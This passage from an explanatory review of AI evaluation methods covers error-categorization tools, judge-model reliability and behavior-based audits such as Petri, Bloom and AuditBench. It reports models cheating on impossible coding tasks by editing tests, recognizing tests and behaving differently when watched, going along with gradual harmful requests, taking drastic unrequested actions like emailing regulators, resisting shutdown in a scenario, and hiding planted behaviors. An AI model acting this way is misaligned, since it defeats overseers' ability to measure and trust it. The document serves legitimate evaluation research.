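Language models also checked the cards. Two compared each card with the files it cited, and a third decided when they disagreed. People did not do a full check. The test measured only whether the statements in a card were correct, so a card could pass with important sections missing.

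Omissions were the larger problem in a second test. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write cards from research papers. They compared the output with 2,541 reference documents for models and datasets, which drew on the papers, the code and the Hugging Face pages. The best model, a version of Qwen3, scored 4.5 out of 5 for sticking to the source but left out about 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. Also giving it the code and Hugging Face pages barely helped. The models as a group filled in more than 70% of the fields on basic details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethics.

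These scores call for some caution because language models wrote the reference cards, and people checked samples of them. The top-scoring version of Qwen3 had also selected the passages on which the references were based, which may have given it an advantage. Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review.

AdaQE-CG, from the same team, also tries to fill the gaps. If neither the paper nor the model's web page has information for a field, it adapts content from the cards of similar models. It transfers intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations this way, but never details such as the developer's name.

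This is risky because two models with the same design may have different weaknesses if their developers trained them on different data, and readers can't tell a borrowed limitation from one that someone has tested. Borrowing limitations could also fill blank cards with the general warnings that Chae and colleagues complain about.

The evaluation of AdaQE-CG also shows that results can depend on who judges the cards. Six students, in two groups, rated 50 sets of model cards on five qualities, including accuracy and usefulness. Both groups rated cards finished by human annotators highest on every quality, with average scores of 3.98 and 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.74 and 3.32 for AdaQE-CG's cards. Two language models also judged the cards. One ranked the human-finished cards last of the four types overall, and the other scored them slightly below AdaQE-CG's. This doesn't invalidate Toma's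 results, because checking a fact against a file is a narrower task than judging quality, but it is a reason to have people check generated cards before relying on them.

The evidence supports using language models to tidy existing cards and to draft the sections on architecture, training and published results. Better models will probably make fewer copying errors than the ones tested, but they still won't be able to supply information that nobody has recorded. A language model can't determine from a repository which uses the developer had in mind, or whether the training data included another model's output, which Chae and colleagues say developers rarely disclose. Similarly, someone had to label abuse images by race and run the classifier on them to get the 61.3% detection rate in OpenAI's card.

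MCGenie was supposed to write "Insufficient information" when it lacked the material for a section. It left the results for combinations of groups empty in 41 of its 48 model cards. An empty section is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model than a limitation taken from a different model.

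## Why are the errors of generative systems harder to find and sort?

Using a slice finder requires knowing each input's properties and whether the model got it right. Some tasks for language models provide both kinds of information. When Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on their test of code lookups, it returned a group of questions that the model got wrong 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also had known answers when they tested active slice discovery on toxic comments. Most chatbot requests don't come with both kinds of information, and neither does much of the work people give to AI agents, which are generative systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or searching the web.

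### Four assumptions that fail

Many requests have no single right answer. One question in a medical benchmark is what Tasmar contains. GPT-4o replied that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and described how it works and its risks. The benchmark's reference answer also names tolcapone, but adds 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and lactose. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the reply as a failure. The reply does fail someone who can't tolerate lactose, but it would probably satisfy someone who found the box in a relative's cupboard. A grader has to decide what the person wanted to know before marking this answer right or wrong.

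A wrong answer can also have several possible causes. If a model states that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, it may have learned a false fact, or it may have confused two molecules with different roles. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this example to show that the boundaries between error categories are unclear. A slice finder avoids this problem by grouping inputs instead of explanations, but a high error rate on differential equations could still come from misread questions, bad arithmetic or the wrong method.

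Slice finders also assume that if a model fails on an input once, it will fail on it again. This is usually true of a classifier. Language models often choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the output can still change, because servers process requests in batches, which can affect the result. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two equivalent runs of a coding agent at temperature zero. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

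A steady average can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a coding agent under the same conditions scored an average of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet the agent passed only 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A slice finder that used only one of these runs would treat every chance failure as a lasting weakness. Scores can vary widely on longer tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

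*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting a single run and describes two measures that use several. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k (at least one success)

pass^k = p^k (success every time)

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5), but only a 16.8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can retry until the code works, while pass^5 matters to a company that lets the agent handle refunds unattended.

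The last assumption is that each input is independent of the others. In a conversation or an agent's task, each step builds on earlier ones, so an early error can lead to later errors that hide the original cause, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). Even people who read the whole record may disagree about where the failure began. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 289 logs of AI agents working together, including a group that averages 33 steps per log. Three experts independently marked the steps that led to failure. Only 16.2% of the marked steps were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

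The experts seem to have disagreed because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step than one who would have let them start by writing code. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the experts spent about half an hour on each of the longer logs.

Researchers also differ on what to count. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have made the task succeed, while some projects record every mistake in the log. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) discussed each uncertain case until they agreed on one responsible agent and one step. The resulting answer key accepts only one answer per case, so a tool that picks another defensible step gets no credit.

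### ErrorMap: diagnose each failure, then sort the diagnoses

When inputs have few recorded properties to group by, developers can group the failures by cause instead. ErrorMap, a tool by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, does this with a judge model. It starts with answers that a benchmark has already marked wrong, whereas other tools use judge models to score conversations in simulated scenarios.

1. The judge receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
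2. It lists what a correct answer needs and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting evidence.
3. It picks out the first major error and gives it a short label, on the theory that later mistakes often follow from that one.
4. A language model reads the labels in batches and proposes categories, revising them after each batch.
5. It assigns every label to exactly one category. ErrorMap can then repeat the last two steps within each category to create subcategories.

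One benchmark question asks for all positive whole-number solutions to a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The only solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in their three orders. A small Gemini model found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer. It also stopped searching without checking whether any solution had 9 as its largest number. The judge noted both faults and labeled the failure "Incomplete solution set". Another judge might reasonably have labeled it incomplete reasoning, which is a separate category in the finished hierarchy.

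The levels of the hierarchy run from specific to general. For example, when a model was asked how John of Brienne became king of Jerusalem, it left out his marriage to Queen Maria. The judge labeled this error "Missing Historical Basis", which falls under "Background Context Omission", then "Missing Contextual Details", and finally "Missing Required Element".

### What ErrorAtlas found

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets covering general knowledge, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, or 7,049 in total. The result is ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 categories meant for comparing models. These are the six most common:

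| Category | What the model did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Left out something the task called for | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstood the task or the type of output | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | Drew a wrong inference | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | Mislabeled an object, concept or person | 9.0% |
| Computation error | Got a calculation wrong | 8.5% |
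| Output formatting error | Broke a rule about structure or format | 7.7% |

The top category appeared in 82 of the 83 models, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have paid it too little attention compared with faulty reasoning and invented facts. That seems fair, because an answer with something missing can look fine to a reader who doesn't know what it should include.

The ranking of error types depends heavily on the mix of datasets, just as an aggregate error rate depends on the mix of people in a test set. On three hard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, logical reasoning errors made up 35% of failures, computation errors 22% and missing elements only 8%. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the shares may be quite different for current models.

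ErrorMap may be more useful for comparing two particular models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on one set of benchmarks, and ErrorMap showed that Pro made far fewer computation errors and left its reasoning incomplete less often. A customer whose work involves little arithmetic might decide that Flash, the cheaper model, is good enough.

The number of categories is partly a design choice. By default, ErrorMap's instructions tell the language model to aim for 25 categories, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left rare or uninformative ones out of ErrorAtlas. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, make the general point that such categories are labels chosen by researchers and only approximate the underlying ways a model fails. They suggest that the number of categories grows with the logarithm of the number of failures collected:

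categories found ≤ A + σ ln(failures)

Here A and σ are constants for a given use of the model. With σ at 1.85, which they base partly on ErrorAtlas, finding five more categories would take about 15 times as many failures. They postulate this growth rule, and a few published category counts only weakly support it. But it fits their advice to catalog the failures of one narrow use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, where the same few problems probably recur.

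### How Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the categories

Most of the checks used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91.1% of the judge's diagnoses on average. Given a failure, its assigned category and a random alternative, the model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is easy because a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Distinguishing a missing element from incomplete reasoning is much harder. The categories also covered 95.2% of the sampled failures, but broad categories can do that without being precise.

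Rewording the judge's instructions sometimes changed which error its labels described. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues read 100 pairs of labels it produced for the same failures under different wordings. In 75 pairs, the labels shared an idea or differed only in how specific they were, but in the other 25 they described different errors.

The categories were more stable. Rebuilding them from a larger sample with new wording reproduced about 88% of them. A smaller model given half the original sample found most of the common categories, but only 52% of them overall.

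The main comparison with human judgment used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose creators had sorted GPT-4o's mistakes by hand. The share of mistakes in each of ErrorMap's categories was similar to the share the creators found. This is encouraging, but the shares can match even if the people and the judge put different mistakes in each category. Checking whether they agree on individual mistakes requires people to sort the same ones as the judge.

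### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) reports a check of this kind on a single category, which it calls Compositional Collapse. In these cases, a model identifies a necessary part of a problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, but later drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted school math problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable answers, of which 1,546 were wrong. Beesetty used a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for evidence of Collapse and two other kinds of failure.

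Half of the wrong answers (50.1%) had evidence of more than one category of failure, although Collapse at first appeared to be the most common in every model. Nearly all of the answers with multiple categories combined Collapse with Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are right and a later mistake spreads through the rest. For example, an answer that includes a quantity in step one but omits it in step four fits both descriptions.

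Beesetty's program gave each failure a single category by testing for the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse came first, so any failure that fit both Collapse and another category was counted as Collapse. When Drift was tested first, it became the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models. Across the six possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. ErrorMap doesn't use ordered tests, but it also gives each failure only one label, and its rule of choosing the first major error might affect the shares in a similar way.

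Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to read 179 of the transcripts. He measured their agreement with the judge by kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. On whether the answer was correct, kappa was 0.932. The speakers considered 142 answers wrong, and for these they also said whether the model had noticed something and then dropped or misused it:

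| | Person sees Collapse | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge does not | 14 | 34 |

The person and the judge agreed on 72 of the 142 transcripts, or 50.7%. The judge answered yes so often that chance alone would have produced 45.7% agreement, so kappa was only 0.093.

### Whose fault was the disagreement?

The low figure could mean the category is too vague for anyone to apply, or that this judge applied it oddly. To find out, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language rate the same 142 transcripts. On the 121 where both people gave a definite answer, their kappa was 0.659, while neither person's agreement with the judge was above 0.094. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently.

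The judge's instructions turned out to be the main problem. They differed from the human ones in four ways:

- They counted parts that the model had "noticed or invented", while people considered only parts it had noticed.
- They asked for evidence of every type of failure, which may have encouraged the judge to find some. People answered one yes-or-no question.
- They had no worked example.
- They told the judge to compare each answer with the reference answer.

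Beesetty gave the same model the human raters' instructions word for word. The model's agreement with the second human rater rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 transcripts, almost as high as the agreement between the two human raters. He can't say which of the four differences mattered most. The human raters and the revised judge also shared a worked example, so they may agree partly because it led them all to the same narrow reading.

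The result weakens the case for validating one judge model with another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.333 with the original judge but no more than 0.090 with either person. Two models can share a misreading, so Qwen's 91.1% approval of ErrorMap's diagnoses is weaker evidence than it seems. But Beesetty tested one category, on math problems with only eight underlying structures. His study shows that a check by a second model could miss unreliable categories, not that ErrorAtlas's categories are unreliable.

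### When the benchmark is wrong

Overall, the judge reported Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers did. Beesetty compared the languages and traced much of the excess to two problems. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the correct answer is that 89% of the puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations did not say that these 13 had spots. A model that read the translation correctly would answer 11%, and the benchmark would mark it wrong.

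All twelve models scored 0% on these problems in both languages. The judge, which had the reference answer of 89%, reported Collapse in 27 of the 32 transcripts that Beesetty checked, while the two groups of people reported it in 4 and 8. Outside this set of problems, the judge reported Collapse only 1.17 times as often as people did. A slice finder could have misled a developer in the same way. It would have flagged Bengali as the worst language, since Bengali appeared only in these problems, and the developer might have spent weeks improving the model's Bengali when the translation needed fixing.

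Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares categories of failure across models:

1. Change the order in which the program tests for categories. If the most common one changes, report how many failures show evidence of each category instead.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people rate a sample, including the hard cases. An early sample from six languages showed almost no difference between how often people and the judge reported Collapse, because the first reviews to come back were for languages in which the models did best.
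4. If the judge reports a category more often than people do, or less often, read the items responsible before blaming the judge or the models.

The first two take almost no extra work because they reuse verdicts the judge has already given. The human ratings take more work, but without the second group of people, Beesetty would have wrongly concluded that the category itself was unusable.

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) also shows why the checks matter. It examines how a model's reasoning changes when developers compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely. Two people who sorted 300 outputs into six categories agreed closely (kappa 0.906). But two passes by judge models over 600 outputs agreed only 71.3% of the time, and for Confidence Snowballing, in which one early error spreads through otherwise sound reasoning, they never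 agreed in 36 cases. One of the main findings is that this category fell from 15.8% of a small model's wrong answers to almost none after compression. Oladri and colleagues say they have less confidence in this category, and since the judges never agreed on it, the drop could easily reflect how the judge sorted the answers.

Letting a failure have several causes avoids the problem of test order. In *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), two researchers assigned as many causes as they saw fit to failed runs by AI agents that test computer systems for security holes. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.71 on a sample of 60 runs. They were working out the categories as they went, so people new to them might agree less.

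### CASPER: using slices to choose what to retest

Grouping can also help when nobody needs to name the cause of a failure. After changing a model or its instructions, developers rerun old tests to check that nothing has broken, a practice called regression testing. Running every test is expensive, a single new failure may be due to chance, and the overall score can hide declines on some tasks. In an experiment in *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), new instructions raised a coding agent's success rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, but it did worse in 12 of 60 groups of tasks.

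CASPER helps developers find such groups without rerunning every test. It uses logs from the old version to calculate ten signals for each task, such as the share of steps the agent spent testing its work and how often it returned to the same file. An evolutionary search then starts with random groupings of the tasks and keeps, combines and alters the better ones over thousands of rounds. A grouping is good if tasks in the same group have similar signals, the groups are distinct, and the agent succeeds on nearly all or almost none of the tasks in each group.

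After a change, CASPER reruns one to four tasks from each group. It uses the new results and signals to estimate which groups have got worse and ranks those first for further testing.

Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, with two changes of model and two changes of instructions. In an average CASPER group, 97% to 98% of tasks had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for ordinary clustering. But CASPER's search also used the results and was designed to produce this consistency, while the clustering methods used only the signals.

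The ranking itself is a better test. Muse and colleagues scored it by how early in the list the worsened groups appeared, and CASPER beat a random order by 7.7% to 49.5%. A random order is a weak baseline, and the scores come from the best of 12 versions of CASPER for each change. The random order also required no reruns, whereas rerunning four tasks from each of 52 groups means running 208 of the 500 tasks before there is a ranking. With only one task rerun per group, the gains were 7.7% to 34.0%.

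Chance variation may also have affected which groups counted as worse. Muse and colleagues set the temperature to zero to limit randomness, but they counted a group as worse if it had even one more failure than before. If tasks changed result as often as they did in *WatchPoint*, a group of ten would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one change (1 − 0.885¹⁰), even if the system had stayed the same. Some of these changes would cancel out. Repeated runs would show more clearly which groups had really got worse.

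CASPER handles long agent logs, which earlier slice finders weren't designed for, but it still needs a right answer to check the agent's work against. Each software problem comes with tests that the agent's code must pass, and one of the ten signals compares the agent's edits with the accepted fix. CASPER's groups are slices only in a loose sense, because their members share a pattern in the logs but may not share a property that anyone can describe.

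## How does behavior-based evaluation of generative systems work, and how far can it be trusted?

CASPER depends on tests that an agent's code must pass. Behavior-based evaluation measures how often a system behaves in a described way, so it doesn't need a right answer.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent cheats when a task turns out to be impossible. The evaluation has five steps:

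1. Describe the behavior, for example "edits the tests, or writes code that only works on the tests, instead of fixing the bug".
2. Build situations in which it could appear. The agent might get a bug to fix, a test that no honest fix can pass, and an instruction to leave the tests alone.
3. Run the agent in each situation and save the transcript.
4. Have a judge model score each transcript against the description.
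5. Report the share of transcripts that score above a chosen threshold.

If the judge flags 20 of 100 transcripts, the rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.08

This margin covers only chance variation between similar situations. The rate could also be wrong if the agent recognized the test, the situations were implausible, or the judge misread the transcripts. A different set of situations might also have given a different rate.

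Researchers used to write such situations by hand. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write inputs meant to provoke harmful replies from another model. They then used language models to write whole sets of questions about a described behavior, which they called model-written evaluations. Newer tools let a model run the entire conversation.

### Petri: an auditor, a target and a judge

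Anthropic released Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, in October 2025. It uses three models. The auditor runs the test, the target is the model being tested, and the judge scores the result. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, an audit works like this:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to try.
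2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's instructions, invents a user and defines tools, such as an email account.
3. The auditor and the target exchange messages, for up to 30 turns by default. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real email goes out.
4. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
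5. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy, and cites the messages behind each score.

The researcher can then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The narrow lead is hard to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledges, Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested.

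The pilot was more informative about whistleblowing. The auditor gave the target a routine task, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of company wrongdoing among the files. Some targets tried to report the company to outsiders. Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the target's freedom to act on its own generally had the largest effect, lowering GPT-5's average score from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some targets even reported companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests they were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. Comparisons like these are more useful than an overall score because they show which conditions bring out a behavior.

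Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors ran every seed on each target, and three judges from different companies scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best.

With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations, so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* gives the date as May 7, 2026. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) relies on it heavily to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

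### Bloom for one behavior, Docent for existing transcripts

Bloom measures one behavior across many scenarios and doesn't let the auditor rewind the conversation. This makes its rates easier to interpret, since a rate that included retries would partly depend on how many times the auditor tried again. Petri 3.0 includes Bloom, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* offers more than 20 ready-made behaviors.

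Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by secretly instructing a model to show one of ten quirks and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom found a clear difference for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. This is a fairly easy test, because a model told to show a quirk probably shows it more obviously than one that picked it up in training.

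A Bloom rate can still mislead someone who doesn't read the transcripts. When Claude Sonnet 4 had more time to reason, it favored itself less often in choices between several options because it increasingly noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. From the rate alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that it had become a fairer judge.

Docent, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, analyzes existing transcripts. An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so people can't read many of them in full. A user asks a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a language model answers it for each transcript. Transluce describes a second step that groups the answers by cause.

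On InterCode, a benchmark for agents, Docent showed that the agent kept trying to use software packages missing from the test environment. Installing them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so the missing packages had caused about 30% of the failures. Like a slice finder, Docent can't find a behavior that doesn't appear in the data.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already affected the results of behavior-based evaluations. It can also grow during training. In one training run described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, signs of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late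 one.

There are two common ways to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. One is to count how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The other is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the first as a lower bound on awareness and the second as close to an upper bound.

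How often a model mentions being evaluated can differ greatly from how often it can recognize a test when asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured both for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In two groups of alignment tests, the model reasoned openly about being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of transcripts. When asked directly, separate copies of GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of test, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The format often gave the test away, for example through a request for a file called "solution.py".

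Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does, and models are also suspicious of some real requests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had two Claude models respond to harmful requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT. In about 1% of cases, the model said it might be in a test. A model that behaves well whenever a request looks suspicious would therefore also behave well in some real cases, so the greater danger is harm that looks like ordinary work.

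Petri 2.0 is designed to make tests harder for the target model to recognize. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to add concrete details and remove obvious bait. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned a test. Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much they reduced unspoken awareness, which matters more if a model learns not to mention the tests it recognizes.

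The changes also led several targets to take less unrequested initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the bait, because it now appeared later and among more routine material. A lower score can therefore mean that the target never faced the choice the seed was meant to test, rather than that it behaved better.

### Scenarios that don't look real

Kissane and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was the audit. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the wrong transcript. It would be 50% if the judge couldn't distinguish the two.

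In audits of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheats on impossible coding tasks, the win rate was 4.6% with Petri's standard setup. Giving the auditor real code, system instructions and tool descriptions to copy from raised the win rate to 32.8% without significantly changing the cheating rate. This is mildly reassuring about the older audits, but the result covers one model and five scenarios, and a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it.

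Real materials help less when the situation is strange. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with them. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials brought it to 19.3%. Some of the gap may come from the judge's bias, because when Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, the judge tended to pick the harmful ones as tests.

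Dish, an add-on for Petri, runs the target inside the software people use it with, such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs, the target gets the same instructions and tools as in production.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish and a second method, critique refinement. Each time the auditor is about to act, it drafts four versions. A copy of the target criticizes each version, the auditor revises it, and this happens twice. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. These are the realism win rates for critique refinement, with the target itself as the judge:

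| Target | Standard Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Dish raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 on coding tasks, but only to 2% or 3% for the other models. Using both methods worked better than either alone. Even so, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could nearly always tell an audit that used critique refinement from a real conversation.

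More realistic audits also produced different behavior. GPT-5.5 scored as less concerning, largely because these audits never combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. In the cruder audits, it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when a scenario combined all three. Sonnet 4.6 scored as more concerning. It had refused harmful requests when they were obvious, but it often went along with them when they came up gradually in routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its own reasoning. An evaluator who used only the cruder audits would have overestimated the problem with GPT-5.5 and missed the one with Sonnet 4.6.

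The revised audits were more realistic, but they drifted from what the seed was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. Using a similar amount of computing for longer audits with more retries turned up more concerning behavior, though in less realistic settings. Longer audits may therefore be the better choice for finding out what a model can do, while realistic audits are better for estimating what it usually does.

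Convincing individual messages aren't enough to make an audit realistic, either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose prompts were hard to tell from real users' prompts, but giving it to a Petri auditor didn't make the audits more realistic.

### Judges that misread transcripts

Beesetty found that judge models can be unreliable at assigning causes to failures, and scoring a behavior raises similar problems. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that the model and the humans ranked the transcripts in the same order.

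A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate rate. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, the order would stay the same, but transcripts that deserved a 5 would get a 7 and count as showing the behavior. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most consistently on the low and high ones.

False alarms matter most when a behavior is rare. If p is the true rate, s is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f is the share of innocent transcripts that it flags, then:

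measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a behavior occurs in 1% of transcripts, and the judge catches 90% of the real cases but also flags 2% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged transcripts are false alarms. An evaluator who knows s and f can correct for this:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

To estimate a judge's error rates, people have to label a sample by hand, which UK AISI recommends for any automated search of transcripts. The sample has to be fairly large, because a judge that raises no false alarms on 40 transcripts without the target behavior could still have a false alarm rate as high as 7%.

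The number of dimensions a judge scores at once can also affect its accuracy. Ahlqvist and colleagues labeled 65 transcripts that had been flagged for test awareness. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched their labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all the dimensions together. Judges can also be inconsistent. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5 often did. Consistent scores can still be wrong, though, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

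Some disagreement comes from the description of the behavior. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, the speaker says that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy. Docent therefore helps users turn a vague idea into detailed rules for the judge, which experts can criticize before anyone relies on the rate.

### Results that depend on the seeds and the auditor

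Anthropic notes that Petri's scores depend on the mix of seeds, which it calls largely arbitrary. Suppose 20 of 100 seeds give a model a chance to cheat, and it cheats in half of them. The measured rate is 10%. Adding 100 seeds that offer no chance to cheat halves the rate to 5%, although the model hasn't changed. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same seeds.

The results can depend on the auditor, even if the description of the behavior stays the same. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) tested this with four combinations of auditor and target, usually running 20 audits per condition. In one combination, the average score for cheating on impossible coding tasks fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 when the auditor also had real code to draw on. In another, giving the auditor transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the score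 from 1.7 to 6.1.

The transcripts mattered little. Most of the increase remained when the auditor got only the summary of the benchmark's paper, which probably helped it design better temptations. The target was no more likely to cheat in a given situation. Slater and colleagues found no such effect when they framed the same behavior differently, and neither resource consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

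The drop with real code conflicts with Kissane's finding that such materials made no significant difference, possibly because the two studies used different models. Slater and colleagues also tried Kissane's collection of materials, and scores fell in three of the four combinations.

Bloom's results also depend on the models that run it. One of the quirks in Gupta's test was a tendency to get peppier as a conversation continued. When GPT-5 played the user, the quirky model scored only about one point higher on average than the ordinary one, compared with about six points when other models played the user. The model that invents the scenarios can also bias them. When the topic was political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did.

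The most practical remedy is to try several auditors and sets of seeds, and to publish the full configuration with the rate. A conclusion that changes with the auditor reflects the auditor's behavior as well as that of the model being evaluated.

### AuditBench: looking for behaviors that researchers planted

Evaluators usually don't know what a model's hidden behaviors are, so they can't tell how many an audit missed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 known behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to train in each behavior and two to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

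An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs per model with each set of tools, always including ordinary chat. These are some of the results:

| Added tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The target continues raw text outside a chat | 58.0% |
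| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The target continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Petri | The investigator gets summaries and transcripts of 50 audits | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes to the target's internal activity push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

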